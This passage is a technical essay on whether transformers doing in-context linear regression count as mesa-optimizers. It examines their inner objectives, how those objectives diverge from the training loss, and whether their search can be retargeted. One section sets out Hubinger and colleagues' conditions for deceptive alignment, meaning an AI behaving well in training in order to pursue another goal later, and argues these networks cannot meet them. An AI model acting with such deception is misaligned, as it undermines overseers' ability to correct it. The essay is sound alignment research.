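Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and targets, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the targets. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second calculates C and V and arranges them so that V appears at full size in two of a token's four entries, while the terms with C are tiny. V then determines almost all of the standard deviation, so LayerNorm in effect divides C by V. The output layer scales the result back up. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), V is 0.25 and C is 0.5, so the slope is 2 and the prediction for an input of 3 is 3 + 2(3 − 1.5) = 6. The design works well only with many examples, because the query token slightly distorts the averages.

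Hagiwara then trained a transformer with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, which pushes unneeded weights toward zero. According to the paper, the network mainly learned the closed-form calculation. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) adds a comparison with gradient descent, which needed four steps to reach a similar error. A two-layer network this size seems too small to perform four steps, since a known construction uses three layers to perform two steps.

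This evidence is suggestive but narrow. The network learned to reproduce the least-squares estimate itself, which may favor an exact formula, and the problem has only one slope. With many coefficients, the division becomes a matrix inverse, which is much harder to compute with LayerNorm. Hagiwara writes that it remains unclear whether training ever produces the gradient-based solutions in the literature. That claim is too strong for single linear layers, where the trained weights and outputs closely matched the handmade ones.

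If a network does use the closed form, it fails the 2019 definition, because it considers no candidates and the squared error describes only its end point. This is awkward, because the formula minimizes the squared error more reliably than a few gradient steps do. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can overshoot, whereas the formula gives the right slope at any scale. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads a system to pursue a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Least squares is a simple case in which search isn't necessary. One could adopt a broader definition of optimization, but under the original one, two networks that make the same predictions can differ in whether they are mesa-optimizers.

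### Building an objective, then solving it

In a workshop version of their 2023 study, von Oswald and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a learned process in which the network first constructs an internal learning objective and then finds its solution through optimization. The 2019 definition doesn't specify where an objective comes from once the network is running. In the two-step account, the weights supply only the objective's general form, such as "the squared error on these pairs", and the prompt supplies the pairs, so each prompt gives the network a new function to minimize.

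In these networks, the first part is token binding, which forms the training pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues write that the mesa-objective is defined once this step is complete. To represent the objective in this sense, the network needs the pairs in its activations and later layers that act to reduce the difference between prediction and target. It doesn't need to store a formula for the squared error.

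One of their experiments shows what happens when the first part goes wrong. They gave transformers trained on dynamical systems ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and targets alternate. For example, the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. A network that pairs every number with the next one also produces the false examples (2, 2) and (4, 3). Least squares on all four pairs gives a slope of 26/25 and a prediction of about 3.1, but the correct answer is 6.

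The trained networks did do worse than proper regression, and their error rose over the first few examples before it fell. Least squares on the wrongly paired data showed the same rise. The researchers then trained a single separator token to place between examples, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and the predictions improved considerably. This is good evidence for the two-part account, because the networks made the errors that a sound fitting procedure would make with the wrong data. It doesn't show that the fitting procedure is a search, since a closed-form solution would make the same errors.

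The account is ambiguous on that point. Von Oswald and colleagues also write that training "in effect discovered a declarative node". A declarative node is a part of a network whose output is defined as the solution to an optimization problem, regardless of how the network calculates it. By that standard, Hagiwara's transformer qualifies. The phrase "found through optimization", however, suggests that the method matters, as it does in the 2019 definition.

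### Layers with the optimization built in

The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues designed to replace ordinary attention, is a declarative node that the researchers wrote themselves. It takes the keys k and values v of the tokens so far and uses the matrix

Φ̂ = arg min ½ Σ‖v − Φk‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

where "arg min" means the Φ for which the expression is smallest. The first term is the squared error of a linear model that predicts values from keys, and the second penalizes large coefficients. The layer then applies Φ̂ to the query. Here the objective is explicit in the plainest way, because it is part of the layer's specification.

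This still doesn't settle whether the layer searches. The original version calculates Φ̂ with recursive least squares, an exact formula that updates the previous solution whenever a new token arrives. It doesn't produce successively better candidates for the same problem. The 2025 version in MesaNet solves the same kind of problem with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. MesaNet can also stop once the remaining error falls below a threshold. An ordinary transformer has no such check, because every prompt goes through the same number of layers. As in the deep linear networks, however, the repeated steps use only the keys and the query, and the layer uses the values only afterwards.

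The original mesa-layer could not be scaled up because it had to process tokens one at a time during training. Von Oswald and colleagues removed this limit in a new version and used it in language models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of text. They compared these with a transformer and several recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. All the models had the same overall design and differed only in the layer that combines information across tokens.

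MesaNet's average perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) over six collections was 13.79, about the same as the transformer's. Gated DeltaNet, the best earlier recurrent design in the comparison, reached 13.87. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. It was also more accurate at unscrambling words when given a hundred examples (10.1% against 7.0%). But the transformer did better on tasks that required finding specific information in the prompt, where it scored 52.3% and MesaNet scored 41.8%.

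The mesa-layer's main drawback is the extra computation. With 30 conjugate gradient steps, it needs roughly 30 times as many arithmetic operations as simple linear attention. The stopping rule reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss of performance.

The results show that fitting linear models to the context is useful for predicting real text, but not that ordinary transformers learn to do so. Hubinger and colleagues mention an older case of the same kind, a game-playing network called TreeQN that plans by tree search because its designers built the search in. They use it to illustrate what an optimizer inside a network might look like, and note that a more general network might learn something similar. *MesaNet* makes a related distinction, that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. But training discovers the objectives only in part. It determines the keys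 and values, and therefore what each layer has to fit, but the researchers chose the squared error.

### Intervening on the activations

To test whether an ordinary transformer uses the errors that seem to be present in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the effect. Probes can't answer this question, because a network may contain information it never uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the standard method, activation patching. A researcher runs the network on a normal input and a corrupted one, copies some of the activations from the normal run into the corrupted run, and checks whether the correct behavior returns.

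In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 transformers of different sizes on regression prompts of the form y = wx and located the part of the activations that varied with w. They then overwrote that part with its value for w = 0.5, whatever slope the prompt implied. If a network uses its internal w, its answers should now follow a slope of 0.5. The intervention worked in four networks, worked partly in five and failed in 16.

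In the four successful cases, the network clearly represents a solution and uses it. The failures are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a network can predict y₂ from one example without calculating w = y₁/x₁, by calculating x₂/x₁ and multiplying that by y₁. The algorithm that prepares the inputs first and uses the targets last works in much the same way, so it would also leave no w to overwrite. In both the successes and the failures, the experiment tests whether the network represents the solution, not whether it represents an objective.

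In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) came closer to finding an error signal, and did so in a pretrained model, Llama 3 70B. They gave it simple games in which it had to learn from rewards in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the temporal difference error is the gap between the value an agent expected and the value implied by what happened next. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and found a feature in the 34th block that had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Switching it off made the model play worse and less like a standard learning algorithm. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same block did not make its play less like that algorithm. Forcing the first feature to a strongly negative value also made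 later representations of expected value less accurate.

This shows that the model needs something like an error signal to learn from rewards. But it doesn't show that the signal drives an optimization, because removing any important information can hurt performance. A stronger test would change the signal by a known amount and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Such a test might use the two-example prompt. After the first layer, the prediction is 3 and the remaining errors are 1 and 2. A researcher could then change only the second error, setting it to 0. If the later layers reduce the squared error, the prediction should go to 3.3, then 3.45, and approach 3.6 instead of 6. A network that had already computed its answer by other means would not respond this way.

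The researcher could also test for search by replacing the current candidate with a bad one, for example a slope of 4, setting the prediction to 12 and the errors to −2 and −4. A network that searches over w should recover, with predictions of 9, then 7.5, and so on toward 6. A network that calculates the slope by formula would not be expected to correct the change. Networks that output their coefficients step by step, like those in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, might be the easiest to test first, because their candidates are visible in the output.

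No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run either test on the inner objective of an in-context learner. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an edited activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and that a second circuit may do the same job as the one under study. A network that normally searches might therefore fail to recover from a bad candidate because the edit disrupted it.

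## Whether the inner objective differs from the training loss

According to the AI Safety Tokyo post, a mesa-optimizer should optimize something other than the training objective. In-context learners may meet this condition. Training minimizes a squared error, and the trained network appears to minimize a squared error too, but the two errors are measured on different data and can favor different answers.

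### The two objectives

For their experiments on sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues write down both objectives. The base objective is

L(θ) = E[½ Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(s₁, …, sₜ; θ)‖²]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the observations in a sequence, f is the transformer's prediction, θ stands for its weights, and E is the average over all the sequences that the simulated systems can produce. At position t of one particular sequence, the proposed mesa-objective is

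Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

where i runs from 1 to t − 1, and Φ is the matrix of a temporary linear model in the activations. The last term is the same penalty as in the mesa-layer.

| Feature | Base objective | Mesa-objective |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The weights θ | The temporary model Φ |
| Data | All possible sequences | Pairs already seen in this sequence |
| Error on the next observation | Included | Not included, because it is still unknown |
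| Penalty | None | On large coefficients |
| When the minimization happens | During training | At every position of every sequence |

The base objective and the mesa-objective can have different values even on the same data, because the base objective adds up the losses on predictions the network made before seeing each answer, while the mesa-objective measures how well a single model fits the answers already in the prompt. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and leave out the penalty. After the 1, the network has no pairs to fit, so suppose it predicts 0. Its error is 2, which adds ½ · 2² = 2 to the base objective. It can then fit a slope of 2 and predict the 4 and the 8 correctly, so its total base loss is 2. The mesa-objective at the end of the sequence is 0, because a slope of 2 fits every pair, including the first.

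### The objection

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the network has an objective of its own. The critic would argue that training determines the form of the objective, while the prompt supplies the data, and that the network fits past observations only because that is the best way to predict the next one.

When the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible next values, given everything seen so far. For linear regression with Gaussian noise and Gaussian slopes, ridge regression with the right penalty produces this average. Training that lowers the base loss far enough must therefore produce something equivalent to ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly describe their networks as performing inference under the correct assumptions about the data. They attribute the networks' efficiency to settings that training has tuned precisely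 to the process that generates the sequences. So anyone who knew the base objective and the training data could work out the mesa-objective, and it is hard to see what the second objective adds.

This is a strong argument, but it doesn't show that the mesa-objective mirrors the training loss, because the squares in the two formulas have different origins. If researchers trained the network on absolute errors instead, the best prediction would be the median of the possible next values. For Gaussian data the median equals the mean, so ridge regression would still be the best method. The mesa-objective could therefore still use squared errors even though the base objective no longer did.

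The inner objective that works best can also change while the training loss remains squared error. Suppose one target in ten is wildly wrong. For the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 20), fitting a line through the origin by least squares gives a slope of 5. A network trained on such data would have a lower squared error on the next observation if it discounted the third example instead of using least squares.

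The form of the mesa-objective depends heavily on the statistics of the training data. After training, the model can receive data with different statistics while its weights stay the same.

### The ridge penalty

The penalty term provides the simplest case. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, study regression prompts in which the true coefficients have a variance of 1 and the targets contain noise with variance σ². If σ² is known, the best estimate of a single slope minimizes

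Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + σ²w²

and the solution is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²)

With more noise, the examples are less reliable, so the estimate moves closer to 0, the average slope.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the products sum to 10 and the squared inputs sum to 5. If every training prompt had a noise variance of 0.25, the network learns to use a slope of 10/5.25, or 1.90. If it then receives the same examples in a prompt with a noise variance of 4, the best slope is 10/9, or 1.11, but the network still uses 1.90 because its weights contain the old penalty of 0.25. For an input of 3, it predicts 5.71, although the best prediction is 3.33.

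| Slope | Mesa-objective, with penalty 0.25 | The same formula with penalty 4 | Expected squared error of the slope at noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.95 | 14.56 | 1.07 |
| 1.11 | 4.26 | 8.89 | 0.44 |

The last column reflects the base objective, because a prediction's expected error depends on how far the slope is likely to be from the true one. The network is optimizing successfully, since a slope of 1.90 exactly minimizes the objective in its weights. But under the objective that the programmers wrote, applied to the new data, 1.11 is better, and using 1.90 more than doubles the expected error.

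Trained networks seem to behave roughly like this. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on noisy curves at one noise level and tested them at others. In the later layers, the errors generally came closer to those of ridge regression with a penalty fixed at the training noise level.

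### Networks that estimate the noise

A prompt often contains evidence of how noisy it is, although the example assumes that a network can't detect this. The points (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same two sums as (1, 2) and (2, 4), so a network with a fixed penalty gives both prompts a slope of 1.90. But (1, 4) and (2, 3) are nowhere near a common line through the origin, which suggests that their targets are noisy.

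Vladymyrov and colleagues tested whether linear transformers can learn to adjust to the amount of noise in each prompt. They varied the noise between training prompts, each of which contained 20 examples with ten-dimensional inputs. Networks restricted to the GD++ algorithm performed much like ridge regression with the same penalty for every prompt. Less restricted networks with three or more layers adapted to the noise in each prompt. With five or more layers, they did at least as well as a version of ridge regression that first estimated the noise and had two other settings tuned to the task.

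One mechanism in the paper makes the size of a gradient step depend on how badly a line fits the examples. In a simplified analysis, the usual step is multiplied by 1 + ωΣrᵢ², where the rᵢ are the errors that remain after least squares and ω is a negative number in the weights. With ω = −0.1, the network takes the full step on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which leave no errors. The examples (1, 4) and (2, 3) leave errors of 2 and −1, whose squares sum to 5, so the network takes half the step and ends up with a smaller slope. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows theoretically that a single transformer can come close to the best possible predictions on a mixture of noise levels.

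So training doesn't have to fix the penalty, but it still fixes the rule that turns errors into a step size, and it selects that rule for the noise levels in the training prompts. A network can learn to infer from its prompt whatever varied in training, but it doesn't need to infer anything that stayed constant, whether that was the noise level, the linear relationship or the arrangement of the examples.

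Two ideas from the 2019 framework help explain this. The first is unidentifiability, which means that several objectives may fit the training data equally well. If the noise variance is always 0.25, a network with a fixed penalty and a network that estimates the noise accurately will score almost the same, just as an agent that goes to red doors could be looking for doors or for red things. The second is pre-computation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can build a convenient proxy into a mesa-optimizer's objective, so that it doesn't have to infer at runtime what serves the base objective. A fixed penalty is such a proxy. In Vladymyrov and colleagues' experiments, even the less restricted networks behaved as if there were a single noise level when they had only two layers, which suggests that estimating the noise takes extra computation.

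### Means and ends

The critic might reply that even an outdated penalty exists to help predict the next observation, and that a criterion serving only as a means isn't an objective.

The 2019 definition doesn't support this restriction. Hubinger and colleagues say that mesa-optimization occurs when a model performs optimization "because it is instrumentally useful for solving the given task". They summarize the relationship between the two objectives as

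θ* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π is a policy, a way of choosing outputs. In the in-context case, the temporary model Φ takes the place of π, and both maximizations become minimizations because the objectives are losses. Training evaluates only the resulting predictions, not the mesa-objective itself, so in relation to training every mesa-objective is a means to good predictions. The human desire for food, which the paper gives as an example of a proxy, is also a means in relation to the process that produced it. It exists because eating helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people still want food.

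The inner objective would be different if the network fit past examples only as a means of predicting the next observation. A chess player who captures a queen in order to win will ignore the queen if there is a faster win. Similarly, a transformer might represent the expected error on the next observation and fit the examples only when doing so would reduce that error. Its real mesa-objective would then be to minimize the expected error. The gradient descent construction doesn't work this way, since each layer reduces the errors on the examples regardless of the effect on the next prediction. Networks that estimate the noise come somewhat closer, but the mechanism described above uses errors on past examples and doesn't forecast the next error.

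More seriously, the penalty may not be part of the objective at all. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between internalization, in which training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective, and modeling, in which the network represents the base objective as a fact about its situation. They add in a footnote that training can also supply information about the base objective without making it part of the mesa-objective, for instance as part of "a prior on tasks". The ridge penalty fits this description well because it encodes how large slopes usually are and how noisy the targets are. The network that returns 1.90 might therefore have the right objective (accurate prediction) but a false assumption about the noise, which would be an ordinary mistake rather than misalignment.

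We can't tell from the formula which reading is right, because 0.25w² is the same term whether we call it an assumption or part of a goal. One possible test is whether it changes with evidence. An assumption about noise should change after enough scattered examples, as it does in the networks that learned to estimate the noise, whereas a fixed criterion would not. But the test isn't conclusive, because a reasoner who was certain of the noise level would never revise that assumption either.

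The claim that the network's real objective is accurate prediction also has a problem. Researchers have some evidence that networks use the penalized error on past pairs in their search, but nobody has found a network using the expected error on the next observation that way. The 2019 definition therefore favors treating the penalty as part of the objective, even though a statistician would more naturally say the objective is accurate prediction.

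### Objectives that point to the input

Last, the critic argues that the mesa-objective is empty until a prompt supplies the pairs. Hubinger and colleagues allow for objectives that are incomplete in this way. In what they call corrigible alignment, a network acquires a model of the base objective, partly from its input, and its own objective comes to "point to" that model. The network can then correct its goal as it learns more about the base objective.

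An in-context learner also has an objective that refers to its input, but the input has a different role. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) contain information about the current task. They don't reveal how training scored the network's predictions or whether that scoring has changed. More examples can therefore correct the slope but not the criterion for choosing it, unless training has also taught the network to adjust that criterion. In this respect the network is closer to what the authors call internal alignment, in which training builds the objective in and later information doesn't alter it. (A network that learns from rewards in its prompt takes more of its objective from the input, because the rewards also specify which outcomes are good.)

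The built-in part still has content of its own because it determines which numbers count as examples, as the false pairs in regression prompts showed.

### Which mismatches are possible

Hubinger and colleagues divide pseudo-alignment into three types, and in-context regression can in principle produce all of them.

In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is correlated with the base objective in training. Here the proxy is the fit to past observations. A more accurate model of the system normally reduces both the errors on past observations and the error on the next one. But if the system changes partway through a sequence, a better fit to the past can give a worse prediction. Suppose the numbers double and then start to halve: 1, 2, 4, 8, 4, 2. Least squares on all five pairs of consecutive numbers gives a slope of 82/101, or about 0.81, and predicts about 1.6. If the halving continues, the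 next number is 1. The fitted slope matches neither the doubling nor the halving, but it minimizes the squared error when every past pair has equal weight.

Approximate alignment occurs when a network can't represent the base objective exactly. *In-Context Learning with Representations* (2024) describes a trained transformer that performs ridge regression with a penalty that is right at only one prompt length. The transformer underfits shorter prompts and overfits longer ones, even when the noise doesn't change.

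In suboptimality alignment, the least intuitive type, the network has the wrong objective and performs well only because it optimizes that objective badly. If the noise variance is 4 and the mesa-objective has no penalty, the objective's minimum is at a slope of 2, far from the best slope of 1.11. But the first gradient step in the worked example stops at a slope of 1, which is close to the best. Further layers would move the slope toward 2, so the predictions would get worse as the network got better at minimizing its objective. On very noisy prompts, Yan and colleagues' transformers did better than ridge regression with the training penalty. They suggest a similar explanation, that the limited number of layers may have acted as an additional penalty.

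All of these mismatches concern which linear model the network fits. Training would remove an objective that led to clearly worse predictions on the training prompts by changing the weights. The mesa-objective, as von Oswald and colleagues define it, also can't favor one state of the world over another. It depends only on past pairs and the size of the coefficients, so nothing that happens after the prediction can affect its value.

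That also excludes what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later. They say this requires an objective that extends across changes to the weights, a model of the selection process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. An in-context regression objective doesn't meet the first requirement, because it covers only a single sequence and each new observation replaces it.

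## Whether the inner optimizer can be given another goal

Every prompt gives an in-context learner new input-output pairs to fit, but the learner's weights determine what counts as a good fit. The commenter nostalgebraist thinks an optimizer must be able to take on a different objective. He therefore objects to using the word "optimizer" for the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression prompts.

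### A gradient step for one loss

Nostalgebraist contrasts two programs. One accepts any function and computes its derivative, so it can descend a new loss if a user supplies one. The other computes a single formula that happens to be the derivative of some function. He argues that the trained transformers contain only such a formula, the gradient step for squared error, and cannot compute the gradient of anything else.

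A prompt with three examples shows the difference. The inputs are all 1, and the targets are 1, 2 and 9. The slope w is therefore also the prediction, so fitting the model means choosing one number to predict all three targets, and the best choice depends on the loss.

| Quantity to minimize | Best w | Best w if the 9 becomes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 4 (the mean) | 31 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 2 (the median) | 2 |
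| Largest error | 5 (the midpoint) | 45.5 |
| Sum of squared errors plus 3w² | 2 | 15.5 |

Suppose the current candidate is w = 3, and the errors, target minus prediction, are −2, −1 and 6. They add up to 3, so gradient descent on the squared error raises w toward 4. Gradient descent on the absolute error uses only the signs of the errors, −1, −1 and +1. These add up to −1, so it lowers w toward 2. An attention layer built for squared error adds up the errors. It has no operation that replaces each error with its sign, such as 6 with 1, and a prompt cannot add that operation.

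In the last row of the table, a network with a ridge penalty of 3 also answers 2, so a single answer of 2 wouldn't show that a network minimizes absolute error. Changing the 9 to 90 would distinguish the two.

Nostalgebraist concedes that someone could probably build similar layers for absolute error, but says they would just contain a different fixed formula. Bai, Chen and colleagues prove something close to this in *Transformers as Statisticians*. For a wide range of convex losses, there is a transformer in which each attention layer performs approximately one gradient step. Each head in a layer supplies one piece of the loss's derivative, and the layer adds the pieces together. Squared error needs at most three heads per layer, but logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no targets, needs more heads as the approximation becomes more precise. Absolute error has a kink at zero, so the theorem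 doesn't cover it directly, but it covers a version with the kink rounded off, which still gives 2 in the example. In every case the loss is part of the weights, as nostalgebraist expected.

He argues that the word "optimizer" is vacuous unless it requires retargeting, since any program maximizes some function. This is a good objection to definitions based on behavior alone. A program that always prints 4 maximizes a function that rewards printing 4. But the 2019 definition already excludes that program without requiring retargeting, because the program has no candidates and no error signal. Nostalgebraist replies that the transformers fail that definition too, because they don't explicitly represent an objective. But if an error signal that guides a search is enough, the deeper networks can meet the definition, which still excludes most programs.

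### How much of the circuit may change

In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, its author found it sensible to require that the inner optimizer can be given another goal, and edited the post to link to this requirement. But the author wasn't sure what would satisfy it, and asked whether it would be enough if a circuit performed gradient descent on the absolute, squared or largest error depending on the prompt, or if no prompt could switch between them but changing a parameter inside the network could. The author also asked how much of a circuit someone can change before it becomes a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target, and suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, as with other terms in the field such as "agent".

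Whether the goal can be changed depends partly on which algorithm the network runs. If each layer reduces the errors left by the previous one, the change is fairly small. An MLP could write the sign of each error into a spare entry of its token, and the value matrix could read that entry instead of the error. The layers would still pair inputs with targets, weight the examples and add up the results. Every layer would need the same edit, although one edit would be enough for a network that applies a single layer repeatedly.

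The algorithm that prepares the inputs first is much harder to redirect. In the example, most of its layers would compute 1/3 from the inputs and the query, and the final step would multiply this by the sum of the targets, 12, to get 4. If someone replaced the targets with their signs, the result would be 3 × 1/3 = 1, which minimizes none of the losses in the table. The 1/3 is useful only because the loss is quadratic, so minimizing absolute error would require replacing most of the network. This difficulty counts against retargetability in practice, because the algorithm is the one that von Oswald and colleagues found to match their deeper networks.

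Closed-form solutions are just as specialized. Hagiwara reports that the network from one training run had low error even though it may not have used LayerNorm for the division, and suggests that a transformer of that size may have several ways to find the least-squares estimate. So these networks can use different procedures for the same objective, but retargeting requires a procedure that still works when the objective changes.

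### Retargeting as a safety method

Safety researchers care about this property partly because of a proposal by John Wentworth. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he suggests that good interpretability tools, which reveal what a network represents and computes, would let people set an AI system's goal directly. His plan assumes that training gives the system both a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Researchers would locate both, then rewire the search to aim at the concept.

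Wentworth claims that giving the inner optimizer a new goal would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would choose the inner objective themselves. They would still have to choose a good one, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. He also expects researchers to have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, while its search is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from developing first. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) adds that a network's concepts for what people care about may be very fuzzy, which would make them doubtful targets.

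In-context regression is a small test of the assumption about search. Wentworth bases that assumption on the 2019 argument for mesa-optimization and treats "general-purpose" and "retargetable" as the same thing. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't require that the search still work with another objective. A network could therefore be a mesa-optimizer in their sense without containing a search that researchers could usefully rewire in the way Wentworth proposes. A regression network is roughly in that position if most of its layers prepare its inputs for minimizing squared error.

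### Solvers specialized to one function

Defining "optimizer" to require retargetability would exclude some obvious optimizers. Suppose one programmer works out by hand that the gradient in the example is 3w − 12 and types in the formula, while another uses software that can differentiate any loss. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, both programs move to 1.2, then to 2.04, and approach 4. Under Nostalgebraist's requirement, only the second program would be an optimizer, even though both go through the same values of w and compute each step from the same gradient.

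The comparison somewhat understates what the transformer can do, because the formula 3w − 12 isn't in its weights and it has to get the 3 and the 12 from the prompt. So the network does accept a function as input, as long as the function has the form ½aw² − bw with a positive a. A user who wants it to minimize 2w² − 6w can supply the single pair (2, 3). Half the squared error on that pair is 2w² − 6w + 4.5, which has the same minimum, at w = 1.5. The difference between taking any function and hard-coding one is therefore a matter of range. Software that differentiates losses has a much wider range, but it too fails on functions that have no derivative.

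This doesn't mean that a prompt can give the network any goal. A user can make it answer 2 by replacing the three examples with the pair (1, 2), but the user must first work out that 2 is the median, so the network only repeats the result of an optimization the user has done.

Stockfish, a chess program, is a more realistic case of a specialized optimizer. A commenter on Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes it as a search made fast by heuristics that only help with winning. If someone changed the goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search could still run, but those heuristics would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter concludes that the best optimizers for a fixed amount of computation probably can't be retargeted in general. Specialized methods are often far faster, as an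 efficient sorting algorithm is compared with shuffling a list until it is in order.

Wentworth answers that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a rough guide for any destination. He also argues that narrowly specialized systems won't be the generally intelligent ones that carry most of the risk. Another commenter doubts this and expects advanced systems to remain closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

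Regression networks contain both kinds of shortcut. Token binding, which pairs inputs with targets, is like the straight-line distance in a maze, because it would be useful for any loss. The prepared inputs are more like Stockfish's endgame tables, because they help with only one objective.

A solver for one function can therefore still be an optimizer, and the 2019 definition is right to leave retargetability out. But nostalgebraist has identified a real difference, and it comes in degrees. Experiments can test how far a trained network can be redirected, and the answer depends on whether the data, the model class or the loss changes. New data means new pairs, with the same kind of model and the same loss. A new model class means fitting something other than a straight line, such as a decision tree. A new loss means judging the same model on the same pairs by a different criterion.

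### New data and new model classes

The evidence on new data is strong. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. Given 40 examples of a new function, its error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Memory can't explain this, because even the closest match among the 32 million functions covered in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

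Garg and colleagues also tried other model classes, training a separate network for each:

- For linear functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients differed from zero, the network nearly matched Lasso, a method that adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients to the squared error. With ten examples its error was 0.09, against 0.08 for Lasso.

- For decision trees with four levels, its error after 100 examples was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, which is all that the trees depend on.

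- For small neural networks with one hidden layer, the transformer and a network trained directly on the same 100 examples both reached an error of 0.17.

Training can evidently produce many kinds of learning procedure. But Garg and colleagues changed the model class by training a new transformer, so these results don't show that one procedure can switch. (The Lasso comparison also concerns only accuracy, and a network could be equally accurate without minimizing Lasso's objective.)

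One of their tests did keep the weights fixed. They gave linear functions to the transformer they had trained on small neural networks, and with 100 examples its error fell to 0.01. A neural network of this type can represent a linear function exactly, so the transformer could have fit these functions without changing its model class. It also learned more slowly than least squares, at a rate comparable to that of a small neural network trained on the same examples. It was probably still fitting a neural network to the linear data.

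Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested whether a single network could switch between two types of function. Half of its training prompts came from linear functions with 20 nonzero coefficients and half from functions with only two. The network did about as well on each type as a network trained on that type alone, while each specialized network did badly on the other type. For functions with an intermediate number of nonzero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two specialized networks.

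The researchers then tested whether a network could combine what it had learned. They trained one on straight lines and cosine waves, and it fitted each well. Given weighted sums of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably well when one of the two dominated, but erratically when both contributed substantially. A procedure that could minimize squared error over any model class would have fitted these sums easily, because a line plus a wave requires only a few more coefficients. The network also predicted poorly on waves with frequencies that were extremely rare in training.

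A network trained only on straight lines behaved more coherently. It also predicted the sums badly, but its predictions came close to the line of best fit, as those of a least-squares procedure should when the data don't fit a line. Adding the second model class therefore gave the network another option, but not a general method for combining options. Yadlowsky and colleagues didn't look at what happens inside the networks, so we don't know whether the two options share any computations.

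Two more recent papers cover wider classes of functions, but neither makes the loss something a prompt could change. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* considers a single transformer trained on functions from a broad class, with each task described only by the examples in the prompt. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem and measures the learned procedure by its squared prediction error, whatever the function.

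### New losses

Bai and colleagues come closest to showing a change of loss. They trained a 12-layer transformer on a mixture of regression prompts, which had continuous targets, and classification prompts, which had only two possible targets. The network nearly matched least squares on the regression prompts and logistic regression on the classification prompts, two methods that minimize different losses. Networks trained on only one type of prompt did worse on the other type. A standard decoder, the architecture used in GPT-2, gave the same result at every position in the prompt.

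This partly answers the question from the LessWrong discussion, because one set of weights can act as if it had two objectives, depending on the prompt. But the data and the loss changed together, and a network that always made the most accurate prediction it could, given the kinds of data it was trained on, would also treat yes-or-no targets differently from continuous ones. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network must be selecting between algorithms to some extent. But they compared only predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how the network selects or whether the two algorithms share a search procedure.

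The theory of Bai and colleagues also describes something closer to choosing from a fixed list of algorithms than to a search whose goal can be replaced. In one design, an attention layer with six heads checks whether all the targets are 0 or 1, and the network gives the logistic regression answer if they are and the least squares answer if they aren't. In another, the network sets some of the examples aside, runs several learning algorithms on the rest, and favors those that predict the reserved examples best. When Bai and colleagues use this second design to choose among ridge penalties, the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of penalties on the list. The network can't use a penalty far outside the list's range, and it favors penalties according to a fixed loss on the reserved examples.

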